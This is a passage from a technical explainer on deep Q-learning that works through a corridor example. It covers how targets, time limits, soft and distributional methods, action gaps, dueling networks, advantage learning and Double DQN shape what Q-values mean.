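Treating a lost life as an end adds information about the game. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) explains that nearly all Atari games give only positive rewards, so a future with no further reward is the worst possible outcome, and the agent learns to avoid losing a life above all else. The paper calls this rule essential to the published performance. However, the rule ignores how one life affects the next. In the paper's Breakout example, an agent that breaks many bricks before losing a life starts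 the next one with fewer bricks remaining.

*Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that ending an episode when the agent loses a life helps in some of the simpler games. It also reports that earlier researchers found this rule harmful in other games, because the agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The framework leaves the rule off by default. Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, although they acknowledge that this often makes it harder for an agent to learn what a lost life means. Two networks trained on the same game, one under each rule, can therefore have quite different outputs for the same screen without either being wrong.

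Time limits cause a similar ambiguity. Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start another. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens if the program treats the cut-off as an ordinary ending and the agent can't observe how many steps remain. Its example is a grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0, and every episode stops after three steps.

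Next to the larger goal, the best action has a value of −1 + 50 = 49. Two moves away, the value depends on the time left. With at least two steps left and γ = 0.99, it is −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51. With one step left, the goal is out of reach, so the best choice is to stand still, for a value of 0. An agent that can't see the clock has to store a single number for both situations. In a third of its training examples from that square, the move is the last one and the target is just −1. The learned value is

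−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 = 31.34

which is wrong at every moment of the episode. The agent then sets off for the nearest goal even when it has no time to get there.

The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the input, so the same square with a different amount of time left is a different state. If the limit is only there to vary the training examples, they keep bootstrapping at the cut-off, so the target includes the estimated value of the state where the program stopped. The outputs then estimate the return without a time limit.

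They tested the second repair with PPO, the policy-based method that also learns values to guide its training. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps then hopped for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains from this change for simulated walking robots, and notes that researchers often overlook it or don't document it. Without documentation, a reader can't tell which return the learned values are supposed to estimate.

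### Targets that look several steps ahead

All the differences so far concern what the program counts as reward or what happens after the first action. Changing the target can make the second difference quite large. These are the values that four targets give for the same corridor once learning has settled:

| Target | "far", left | "far", right | "near", left | "near", right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
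| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| SARSA, 10% random actions | 7.98 | 8.91 | 7.98 | 10 |
| Two-step, coin-toss data | 7.11 | 7.56 | 7.11 | 10 |
| Soft, temperature 1 | 8.73 | 9.22 | 8.73 | 10 |

The two-step row comes from an *n-step return*. Instead of one real reward followed by an estimate, this target uses n real rewards:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′)

Here sₙ is the state after n steps. If the episode ends sooner, the sum stops there. A single update can carry a reward back n steps, which speeds up learning when rewards are rare. But the actions after the first one come from the recorded play, not from the greedy policy, so the output estimates the return of taking the action once, behaving for n − 1 steps like whatever policy produced the data, and then acting greedily.

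In the table, the data come from an agent that chooses each action by tossing a coin. After moving right from "far", it moves right again only half the time, so the value falls from 9 to 7.56. If the agent always moved right after its first action, the two-step values would equal the ordinary ones. With a replay buffer, the data come from many older versions of the agent, and the outputs reflect a mixture of their policies.

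A program can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the policy of interest would take more often than the old policy did. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), who adapt Q-learning to language models in *ShiQ*, point out that this correction makes the updates vary widely and requires knowing the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions.

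The λ-return in PQN is a weighted average of n-step returns of different lengths, so PQN's outputs also depend partly on how the agent explored. Because PQN doesn't store old play, the behaviour that affects these outputs is at least close to the agent's current behaviour.

### Whole distributions instead of averages

An ordinary Q-value is an average over chance outcomes. In the earlier example, an action that leads equally often to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 has a Q-value of 4.5. An action that always leads to a state worth 5 has the same Q-value, so the output doesn't show whether an action's outcome is certain or random.

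*Distributional* methods represent the difference between the gamble and the sure thing. C51, a variant of DQN from 2017, has 51 outputs for each action instead of one. Each output is the probability that the return will be close to one of 51 fixed amounts, spaced evenly from −10 to 10 in the Atari experiments. A well-trained C51 network would put half the probability near 9 and half near 0 for the gamble, and nearly all of it near 4.5 for the sure thing.

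The target is also a distribution. The program takes the distribution for the next state's best action, which is still the one with the highest average return. It multiplies every possible return by γ, adds the reward, and spreads the probabilities over the 51 fixed amounts. The agent also uses average returns to choose its actions. Each action's outputs describe the possible returns from the same behaviour, taking that action once and then acting greedily.

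In C51, the probabilities for each action sum to one, so they can be confused with the outputs of a policy-based network. A probability of 0.5 is the chance of a particular return if the agent takes the action, not the chance that the agent takes it. Because the possible returns are fixed between −10 and 10, the network can't represent an average return outside that range, even if the real average lies outside it.

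### Soft targets

The last row of the table comes from a target that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The usual measure of variety is *entropy*, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The objective becomes the return plus β times the entropy of the policy at each step. β, often called the *temperature*, sets how much reward each unit of entropy adds.

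Under this objective, the value of a state is no longer the highest Q-value in it but a smooth version of the maximum:

V(s) = β · ln Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/β )

The target is then y = r + γV(s′), and the best policy is random, with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

With β = 1, the best agent moves right about 78% of the time in "near" and 62% of the time in "far". The value of being in "near" is 10.25, although no run of the corridor brings more than 10 in reward, because the value also includes entropy bonuses. A *soft Q-value* is therefore the reward for an action plus the discounted reward and entropy bonuses that follow it, for an agent that keeps acting at random in these proportions. The bonuses can't be subtracted using the outputs alone, because that also requires working out how often the random agent wastes a step.

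As β shrinks, the smooth maximum approaches the ordinary maximum. At β = 0.1, the four corridor values agree with Q* to three decimal places. What the outputs mean therefore depends on how large β is relative to the rewards, and clipping or rescaling the rewards also changes their meaning.

### Language-model logits as Q-values

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each possible next token, the network outputs a raw score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, usually after dividing the score by a temperature, and then divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The soft policy applies the same formula to Q-values.

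Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, build on this match. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is simply the text with the token added, so nothing about it is random. For any set of logits, one can then work backwards through the Bellman equation and find rewards that would make them optimal:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

This formula does not include discounting. When the objective also penalises departures from an earlier *reference model*, the formula has an extra term for that model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

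That result establishes only that some reward fits the logits. It also holds for a network with random weights, so it is no evidence that training has taught a model to pursue anything. A DQN's designers choose the reward before training, and training moves the outputs towards returns for that reward. Here the reward is calculated from the logits afterwards, and a fitting one can be calculated for any logits. Rafailov and colleagues caution that this reward may not be well behaved.

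The probabilities also determine the logits only up to an added constant. Suppose a model has logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with a temperature of 1. The probability of "yes" is 88%, and the value of the state is 2.13. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probability at 88% but raises the value to 7.13. The model writes the same text, but the implied reward for reaching this state has dropped by 5 and the implied reward for either answer has risen by 5. In the corridor, by contrast, the reward of 10 at the exit determines both the level of the outputs and the differences between them.

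The reading gains content when training ties the logits to a chosen reward. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), people choose between two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely, relative to the reference model, to give responses of the preferred sort. Rafailov and colleagues show that the change in a token's log-probability, multiplied by β, equals

r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

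Adding this up over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses have the same prompt, so its value cancels when they are compared. DPO can therefore learn which response deserves more reward, and by how much, without learning how much reward to expect from the prompt.

Ordinary pretraining instead trains logits to predict the next token in existing text. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values is so unlike this task that earlier methods added separate output layers with newly initialised weights. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses a more direct approach, training the logits themselves as Q-values. Its model has to write out a path through a network of points, and is rewarded for reaching the target and penalised for any step between unconnected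 points.

Clavier and colleagues show why a pretrained model is an awkward starting point for such training. If every reward is zero and the objective penalises departures from the reference model, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. But a standard soft Bellman loss is still above zero, because pretraining does not require the levels of the logits to be consistent from one state to the next. Training would adjust those levels for no benefit, and would probably move the model's probabilities away from the reference.

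Their method, ShiQ, measures everything from the reference model instead:

β · (ℓ − ℓ_ref) = r + γβ · ( v(s′) − v_ref(s′) )

Here ℓ and ℓ_ref are the new and old logits for the token, and v and v_ref are the logarithms of the summed exponentials of the new and old logits in the next state. If all rewards are zero, the old logits satisfy the equation. The last token of a response has no next state, so β times the change in its logit equals the reward. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for the finished response, the correct logit for that token is 10 above its old value. The part of the logit that came from pretraining does not measure reward.

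## How the greedy rule turns outputs into actions

The action with the highest output in a state is the *greedy action*. In symbols, the greedy policy is

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

where "argmax" means the action that has the maximum, as opposed to the maximum itself. If two outputs tie, the program needs some way to break the tie, such as taking the action that comes first in its list.

During training, the program uses the *ε-greedy* rule, picking an action at random with probability ε and taking the greedy action otherwise. For the first Atari agents, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 early in training.

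The random pick can land on the greedy action too. In a game with 18 actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action on about 90.6% of steps and each other action on about 0.6%. It therefore takes an action with an output just below the best as rarely as one that loses a life. In the corridor, with only two actions, the agent moves right 95% of the time.

### Why the greedy choice is optimal when the outputs are correct

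An action's Q* value is the expected return from taking that action and then playing optimally, so an agent that takes the action with the highest Q* value in every state acts optimally.

Greedy choice can also improve a policy when the values are not yet Q*. Let Q_π be the exact Q-values of some policy π, and V_π(s) the expected return from state s under π. Let π′ be the policy that is greedy with respect to Q_π. The *policy improvement theorem* states that π′ is at least as good as π from every state. The proof replaces π's choices by those of π′ one step at a time:

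V_π(s) ≤ Q_π(s, π′(s)) = E[ r₁ + γV_π(s₁) ] ≤ E[ r₁ + γQ_π(s₁, π′(s₁)) ] = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V_π(s₂) ] ≤ …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states after one and two steps. Each inequality holds because π′ takes the action with the highest Q_π, which can't be lower than the average Q_π over π's choices. Repeating the replacement forever turns the right-hand side into the return of π′.

In the corridor, for example, the policy "always move left" has Q-values of 10 for moving right from "near" and 0 for everything else. The greedy policy for these values moves right in "near", but the two moves tie in "far". If it moves left there, the new policy's Q-values for moving left and right are 0 and 9 in "far" and 0 and 10 in "near". The greedy policy for those values moves right in both squares, which is optimal. When a round of this procedure brings no improvement, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality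 equation, so the policy is optimal.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) includes deep Q-learning among the methods that follow this cycle of evaluating a policy and improving it. But the theorem guarantees improvement only when the values are exact. A DQN's policy changes whenever an update changes which output is largest, long before the outputs have converged to the previous policy's values. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use the greedy rule, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular update will improve the agent.

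### Outputs are not probabilities

In "far", a correct network for the corridor outputs 8.1 for left and 9 for right. Adding 100 to both numbers, or multiplying both by 3, keeps the output for right higher, so the agent still moves right. Any change that keeps the order of the outputs within each state leaves the greedy policy unchanged, and the number added can differ between states. A network that outputs 1 for left and 2 for right in both squares behaves like a perfectly trained one. An observer who sees only the greedy agent's actions therefore can't work out the level or scale of its outputs.

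The level of the outputs still matters in training, because the target for one state is calculated from the outputs for the next. Adding 5 to both outputs in "near" doesn't change what the agent does there, but it raises the target for moving right in "far" from 9 to 13.5.

An image classifier also has one output per option, and its outputs usually go through a softmax to become probabilities. Someone used to classifiers might do the same with Q-values and read the result as the network's confidence in each action. The table does this for "far", with three different rewards for leaving the corridor:

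| Reward at the exit | Output for left | Output for right | Softmax share for right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 52% | right |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 71% | right |
| 100 | 81 | 90 | over 99.9% | right |

All three rows describe the same task with only the unit of reward changed, and the greedy agent moves right in each. A program that clips rewards during training would turn the second row into the first, lowering the apparent confidence from 71% to 52%.

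The 0.9 difference between the outputs 9 and 8.1 is the estimated loss in return from taking a detour. It doesn't measure confidence or show how accurate the estimate is. A perfectly trained network can have a tiny difference between its two best actions and still be right every time. Bad training can also produce a large difference in favour of the wrong action.

Some agents choose their actions with a softmax, a rule known as *Boltzmann* selection, which Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017) describe in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming*. The resulting percentages are the probabilities with which the agent acts. But those agents often train with different targets as well. For example, the agent with the soft target at temperature 1 moved right from "far" 62% of the time, not 71%.

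### How much an error in the outputs can cost

Suppose every output is within e of Q*. Let a be the greedy action in some state and a* the action that is really best. The output for a is at least as high as the output for a*, so

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − e ≥ Q(s, a*) − e ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2e

In the worst case, the output for a is too high by e and the output for a* is too low by e. One wrong choice then costs 2e, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards. But it will go on using the same outputs. Let L be the largest loss from any state, compared with the optimal policy. The loss from a state is at most 2e for the current choice, plus γL for everything after it. This gives L ≤ 2e + γL, and therefore

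L ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) proves a version of this bound for agents that have to do well in the worst of a range of possible environments. It also covers programs that find only a nearly greedy action, for example because they search only a grid of steering angles. If the chosen action's output can be up to ξ below the maximum, the bound becomes (2e + ξ)/(1 − γ).

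The agent can lose up to 20e when γ = 0.9 and up to 200e when γ = 0.99. For an Atari agent with clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true Q-values lie between −100 and 100. If the outputs can be off by 1, the bound allows a loss of 200, which is the full width of that range, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

The corridor shows that the bound can't be tightened in general. If the output for moving left from "far" is 0.45 too high and the output for moving right is 0.45 too low, both are 8.55. If the program breaks the tie in favour of left, the agent never leaves "far" and loses its entire return of 9, which is exactly the bound, 2 × 0.45 / 0.1. With any smaller errors, it loses nothing.

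For most networks the bound is much too pessimistic. If every output is too high by 50, e is 50 but the agent still acts optimally, because only errors in the differences between outputs for the same state can change an action. The bound is also hard to apply because it requires the largest error over all states and actions, whereas training reduces an average squared error on recorded transitions, measured against targets that are also estimates.

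### The action gap

The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-value in a state is the *action gap*. In the corridor, the gap is 0.9 in "far" and 1.9 in "near". If every output in a state is wrong by less than half the gap, the greedy action is still the best one.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that when the gap between action values is larger, the network is less likely to confuse the best action with another one, but a mistake loses more expected return. They measure the difficulty of a task by how often the agent meets small gaps. When small gaps are rare, the values can be quite inaccurate over much of the state space and still give the right policy.

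A small gap means a small loss only if the agent makes the mistake once. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the correct outputs in "far" are 9.801 and 9.9, and the gap shrinks to 0.099. One move to the left loses only that much, but an agent whose outputs are in the wrong order moves left every time and loses 9.9, a hundred times the gap. Repetition increases the loss here just as it makes eating cake at every visit worse than eating it once. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent more far-sighted, but the outputs in "far" then have to be about nine times as accurate.

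*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that even errors that average to zero can make the choice of action unstable when the gap between the actions' values is small. If the errors in two outputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the wrong action has the higher output about 10% of the time when the gap is 0.9, and about 44% of the time when it is 0.099.

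### Why frequent decisions shrink the gap

A Q-value describes taking an action once and then following a policy. If the agent decides more often, each action lasts for less time and has less effect on the return. For example, if each square of the corridor is divided into ten narrow ones and the agent makes ten decisions in the time it used to make one, the discount factor per decision becomes 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895, so that rewards are still discounted at the same rate per second.

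From the narrow square next to the wall, the agent now needs 20 moves to leave, and the value of moving right is about 8.19. Bumping into the wall wastes one short move and has a value of 8.10. The gap is less than 0.09, about a tenth of what it was in the original corridor, although the values have hardly changed.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove this for tasks that change smoothly over time. Let δt be the time between decisions. During one interval, the agent collects a reward proportional to δt, and the state moves by a distance proportional to δt. The discount factor per decision is γ^δt, which differs from 1 by an amount that is also roughly proportional to δt. Each of these effects shrinks with δt, so

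Q(s, a) = V(s) + (a term proportional to δt)

for every action. In the limit of continuous decisions, all the Q-values in a state equal the value of the state and no longer rank the actions at all. A network's errors don't shrink in the same way. Once they are much larger than the gap, the order of the outputs is likely to be wrong.

Keeping the discount factor per decision fixed doesn't solve the problem. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of about 100 decisions, and if those decisions come ten times as fast, the horizon is only a tenth as long in seconds. The remedy that Tallec and colleagues adopt goes back to Baird's work in the 1990s. The network learns the *advantage* of each action, meaning its Q-value minus the value of the state, divided by δt:

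A(s, a) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / δt

This quantity keeps its size as δt shrinks and ranks the actions in the same order. In their experiments, standard deep Q-learning broke down at short time steps, while the advantage-based method performed similarly across a wide range of them. They also had to adjust the exploration and learning rates to the time step, so dividing by δt is only part of the solution.

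Networks that learn whole distributions of returns have a similar problem. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the return distributions of different actions also become indistinguishable as decisions become more frequent. In tasks with continual random disturbances, the distance between these distributions can shrink in proportion to the square root of the time between decisions, which is slower than the gap between average returns shrinks. If decisions come 100 times as often, the gap between average returns falls by a factor of about 100, but the distance between distributions may fall only by a factor of 10.

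Baird's remedy doesn't carry over directly, because dividing by the interval would keep the averages at a stable size while the rest of the distribution spread out without limit. Wiltzer and colleagues define a distributional counterpart of the advantage with its own scaling and report better control at high decision rates in simulated options trading.

### Dueling networks

Atari agents make 15 decisions a second, and often the choice hardly matters. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) examined an agent they had trained on Seaquest with the two-network target of van Hasselt and colleagues. Across the states it visited, the average state value was about 15, while the average action gap, the difference between the values of the two best actions, was about 0.04. A change of less than 0.3% of the state value is therefore enough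 to reverse the order of those two actions in a typical state. These are the network's own estimates, and the true values may have been closer together or further apart.

Wang and colleagues split the upper part of the network into two streams. Both receive the features from the convolutional layers. One stream outputs a single number, V(s), and the other outputs a number A(s, a) for each action. The last layer combines them:

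Q(s, a) = V(s) + ( A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′ )

Without the subtraction, the network could add 3 to V and subtract 3 from every A without changing the Q-values. Subtracting the average makes the split between V and A unique, but the value stream then outputs the average Q-value over all actions, including ones the agent would never take, and the advantages are measured from that average. For the Q* values in "far", the formula gives V = 8.55 and advantages of −0.45 and 0.45. The real value of being in "far" is 9, and by the usual definition the advantages are −0.9 and 0.

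Wang and colleagues also considered subtracting the maximum of A, which gives 9, −0.9 and 0. They chose the average because it makes training more stable. Neither subtraction changes the order of the actions, so a greedy agent could act on the advantage stream alone.

The dueling design lets a network learn the overall level of a state's action values from every transition, whichever action the agent took. In a test where the correct values were known, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one with 5 actions. When Wang and colleagues raised the total to 10 or 20 by adding actions that did nothing, the dueling network learned faster than the ordinary one. It also scored higher than an ordinary network of about the same size on 43 of 57 Atari games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions.

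They then looked at which parts of the screen affected each stream in Enduro, a driving game. They calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would change V for the value stream, and the advantage of the best action for the advantage stream. This calculation produces a *saliency map*, one of several ways to attribute an output to its inputs.

The value stream was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream was barely sensitive to the screen when the road ahead was clear, but it responded strongly to a car directly in front. The published maps cover only two moments of one game, but they fit the idea that what makes a situation good can differ from what makes one action better than another. An ordinary Q-value is the sum of the situation's value and the action's advantage, so something on the screen can change every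 output a lot without changing which action is chosen.

More recent results cast doubt on how much the two streams help. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) trained dueling networks and ordinary DQNs on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. They used a plain squared error and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The dueling network did no better than the ordinary DQN. The researchers suggest that its benefits may be limited to older implementations, but caution that the comparison isn't conclusive without extensive tuning.

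Their own method gets a shared level without a second stream. The network first outputs a number z for each action, and a fixed last layer then adds a multiple of the average:

Q(s, a) = z(a) + k · (average of z over all actions)

With k equal to the number of actions, the correct values of z for "far" are 2.4 and 3.3. Their average is 2.85, and adding 2 × 2.85 = 5.7 to each gives outputs of 8.1 and 9. The layer has no weights to train, but it changes how an update for one action affects the others. In a table with two actions, an update that raises the output for right by 5 also raises the output for left by 4. The average output for a state therefore adjusts quickly, while the difference between its actions adjusts more slowly.

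On the 57 games, this network matched DQN's best overall score after less than 40% of the training. It also had a larger *relative* action gap, meaning the gap divided by the size of the average Q-value, in the large majority of games. The relative gap can grow just because the Q-values fall. For example, if both outputs in "far" are too high by 10, the gap of 0.9 is 4.9% of their average. Removing the error raises this to 10.5% without changing the gap or the action. Nagarajan and colleagues found that their layer lowered inflated Q-values in every game, so part of the increase in the relative gap may come from the lower values alone. They use the relative measure because their outputs are much smaller than DQN's, and they say they can't yet explain the effect on the gap.

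### Advantage learning

Another approach is to change the target so that the gap becomes larger than it is in Q*. The consistent Bellman operator does this for actions that leave the agent in the same state. In a game, two successive screens are rarely identical, so Bellemare and colleagues also tested a more general method, which they adapted from Baird. *Advantage learning* subtracts part of an action's shortfall from its target:

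(T_AL Q)(s, a) = (TQ)(s, a) − α · [ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

TQ is the ordinary target, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The bracket is zero for the greedy action, so that action's target doesn't change. The formula lowers the target for every other action, subtracting more the further the action's output is below the maximum.

The subtraction repeats at every update, but it doesn't push the outputs down forever. As Kozuno and colleagues show, a table of values settles at

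V*(s) + ( Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ) / (1 − α)

where V*(s) is the highest Q* value in the state. The best action keeps its correct value, and every gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). In the corridor with α = 0.5, moving left from "far" has a value of 7.2 instead of 8.1, and the gap doubles to 1.8. The consistent operator is the same formula with α replaced by γ times the probability of staying in the same state. For moving left from "far", α becomes 0.9, so the gap grows tenfold.

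As with the consistent operator, the greedy policy stays optimal, but the outputs for the other actions lose their usual meaning. Treating the gap in such a network as the return lost by choosing a worse action overstates that loss by a factor of 1/(1 − α).

A wider gap helps only if the errors don't grow along with it. If the target for moving left from "far" is always too high by 0.1, the output settles too high by 0.1/(1 − α), so the error grows by the same factor as the gap. Errors that vary from one round of updates to the next can partly cancel. Kozuno and colleagues derive a bound on the agent's loss that depends on a weighted average of past errors, with weights proportional to 1, α, α² and so on. If the errors are independent and α = 0.9, the standard deviation of this average is less than a quarter of that of a single round's error. Advantage learning should therefore protect an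 agent against random errors much better than against systematic ones.

Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN agents with the new target on 60 Atari games, after choosing α on five of them. They made the games less predictable by replacing the agent's action with the previous one on a quarter of the frames. Over ten runs per game, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the ordinary target on 37 games and lower on one. A variant that also favours repeating the last action was better on 35 and worse on one. With the original DQN settings and 200 million frames of training, the median improvement in score was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the variant. The means were 27.0% and 32.5%, so a minority of games had much larger gains than the rest.

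Bellemare and colleagues also ran the trained networks on the same recorded episode of Space Invaders. Both new targets produced markedly larger action gaps than the ordinary target, and lower, more realistic estimates of state values. This is only one episode, and because both the gaps and the values changed, it is hard to tell which change helped the agents. They suggest that the larger gaps and lower values are connected, because taking the maximum of several noisy estimates inflates the result most when the estimates are close together.

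The method works less well early in training, because the highest output often belongs to the wrong action and the formula then lowers the target of the best one. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022) demonstrate this in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, using a row of 11 squares where the agent moves in its intended direction 70% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the right half of the row. The square at the left end gives a reward of 3, but to reach it the agent must cross squares with a reward of −1. Going left is always best in the long run, but after ten sweeps the outputs are still higher for going right in most squares.

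| Target | Sweeps until the policy is optimal | Average action gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

Zhang and colleagues propose a clipped version that subtracts the extra term only when an action's output is already close to the maximum. An action whose output is far below the maximum keeps its ordinary target, so it can catch up faster than it would without clipping. Catching up still took longer with the clipped version than with the ordinary target, but this test used exact updates without noise, so there were no errors for a wider gap to protect against.

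### Taking the uncertainty of each estimate into account

All these methods keep the greedy rule and change the numbers it compares. Oren and colleagues change the rule. They argue that taking the highest value is clearly right when the values are exact, but that with estimates the choice should also depend on how uncertain each one is. Their rule first shrinks every estimated advantage towards zero:

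shrunken advantage = estimated advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the variance expected among true advantages. The agent then makes actions with a high shrunken advantage more likely and the others less likely, without moving too far from its current policy.

Suppose two actions have estimated advantages of 2 and 1, with error variances of 4 and 0.25, and τ² is 1. The greedy rule selects the first action. After shrinking, the advantages are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second action ranks higher because its estimate is more reliable.

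Oren and colleagues report better overall results in 9 × 9 Go, chess and simulated robot control, but their systems keep a separate policy, unlike a DQN. To use the rule, a DQN would need an estimate of the error in each of its outputs, which the standard network doesn't provide. The derivation also assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the maximum in DQN's target tends to push its estimates upwards.

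## How far learned Q-values are from real returns

The outputs of a trained DQN are usually higher than the returns its agent collects. For example, if a network outputs 12 for moving right from "far" and the agent then walks straight out for a return of 9, the output was 3 too high. *Overestimation* means that an estimated Q-value is higher than the return the agent's greedy policy obtains. One cause is the maximum in the training target, which tends to select estimates that are too high.

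### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 10, and each output is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each output is correct on average, but the higher of the two averages 10.5. It is 9 only when both outputs are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 11 otherwise.

Now suppose that m actions have the same true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. On average, the highest output exceeds the true value by

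(m − 1) / (m + 1)

The m errors divide the interval from −1 to 1 into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2/(m + 1). The excess is the highest error, which is on average 1 − 2/(m + 1). That is 1/3 for 2 actions, 0.6 for 4, and about 0.89 for the 18 actions of some Atari games. If the errors lie between −e and e instead, the excess is e times as large, and γ times that amount enters the target. Van Hasselt and colleagues credit this result to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

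Errors raise the average of the highest output most when the actions' true values are equal. In "far", where moving right is better by 0.9, errors between −1 and 1 raise this average only from 9 to about 9.06, because the output for left is rarely higher. In "near", where the gap is 1.9, they raise it by less than 0.0001.

Errors don't have to be random to make the highest output too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider a state with m actions whose true values are all equal. They prove that if the errors add up to zero and their average square is C, the highest output is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions and errors of +1 and −1, this minimum is exactly 1.

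They also demonstrate the effect with noise-free data. For each of ten actions with the same true value, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a set of sample states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible polynomials matched the sample states exactly but were further off between them, which made the overestimation worse. A more flexible network therefore may not fix the problem.

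### How the excess reaches earlier states

An overestimate spreads backwards just as a reward does. If the output for moving right from "near" stays 1 too high, the output for moving right from "far" settles 0.9 too high, and both outputs for moving left settle 0.81 too high.

Each state can also add an excess of its own. Suppose a task never ends, every state has 18 equally good actions, and every output has an independent error of up to 0.1 in either direction. Taking the maximum then adds about 0.09 at each step. If B is the average excess of the outputs, training settles where

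B = γ(B + 0.09)

With γ = 0.99, B is almost 9, a hundred times the excess that a single maximum adds.

Some exploration methods deliberately give high values to actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it will try them. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation doesn't serve this purpose, because it appears only after updates and isn't concentrated in the parts of the task where the agent has the least data.

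### Comparing the outputs with real returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the excess in practice by training DQN agents with the 2015 settings. They plotted results for six games, including Asterix and Wizard of Wor, with six training runs per game. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps, took the highest output in each state it visited, and averaged these values. After training, they ran the best version of each agent for several episodes and averaged the discounted returns that followed each state. Without bias, the estimates at the end of training would match this average.

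By the end of training, DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the returns, sometimes by a large margin. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so much that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose. DQN overestimated values to some extent on all 49 games tested, even though the games are deterministic and the network is flexible, conditions that favour accurate values. But overestimation didn't always do harm. In Pong, DQN learned to play optimally with values that were slightly too high.

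With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true Q-values never exceed 100, so any higher output must be an overestimate. Detecting overestimates below 100 requires comparing the outputs with returns from real play.

The fall in scores could have had another cause, since training a network on its own estimates can be unstable even without upward bias. A better test is to change only the part of the target that causes the upward bias.

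### Double DQN

DQN uses the older copy of the network both to choose the best next action and to supply its value. If an output is too high by chance, the program is more likely to choose that action, and it then puts the inflated value into the target. *Double DQN*, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues propose, chooses the action with the current network and takes only the value from the older copy:

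y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

Suppose both actions in the next state have a true value of 10. The current network outputs 10.6 for left and 9.7 for right, while the older copy outputs 9.8 for left and 10.5 for right. DQN uses the older copy's maximum, 10.5. Double DQN chooses left because its output is higher in the current network, then uses the older copy's value for left, 9.8.

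If the two networks had independent errors, the value of the chosen action would be correct on average. But the result would be too low because the chosen action is sometimes the wrong one. In the "far" example, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first network would choose left about 15% of the time. The average value would be 9 − 0.15 × 0.9, or about 8.86, which is further from the true value of 9 than the 9.06 from an ordinary maximum. Using separate networks to choose and evaluate actions helps most when the actions are about equally good.

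In Double DQN, the two networks' errors are far from independent, because one network is an older copy of the other. Immediately after each time the copy is updated, the networks are identical, so the training target is the same as DQN's.

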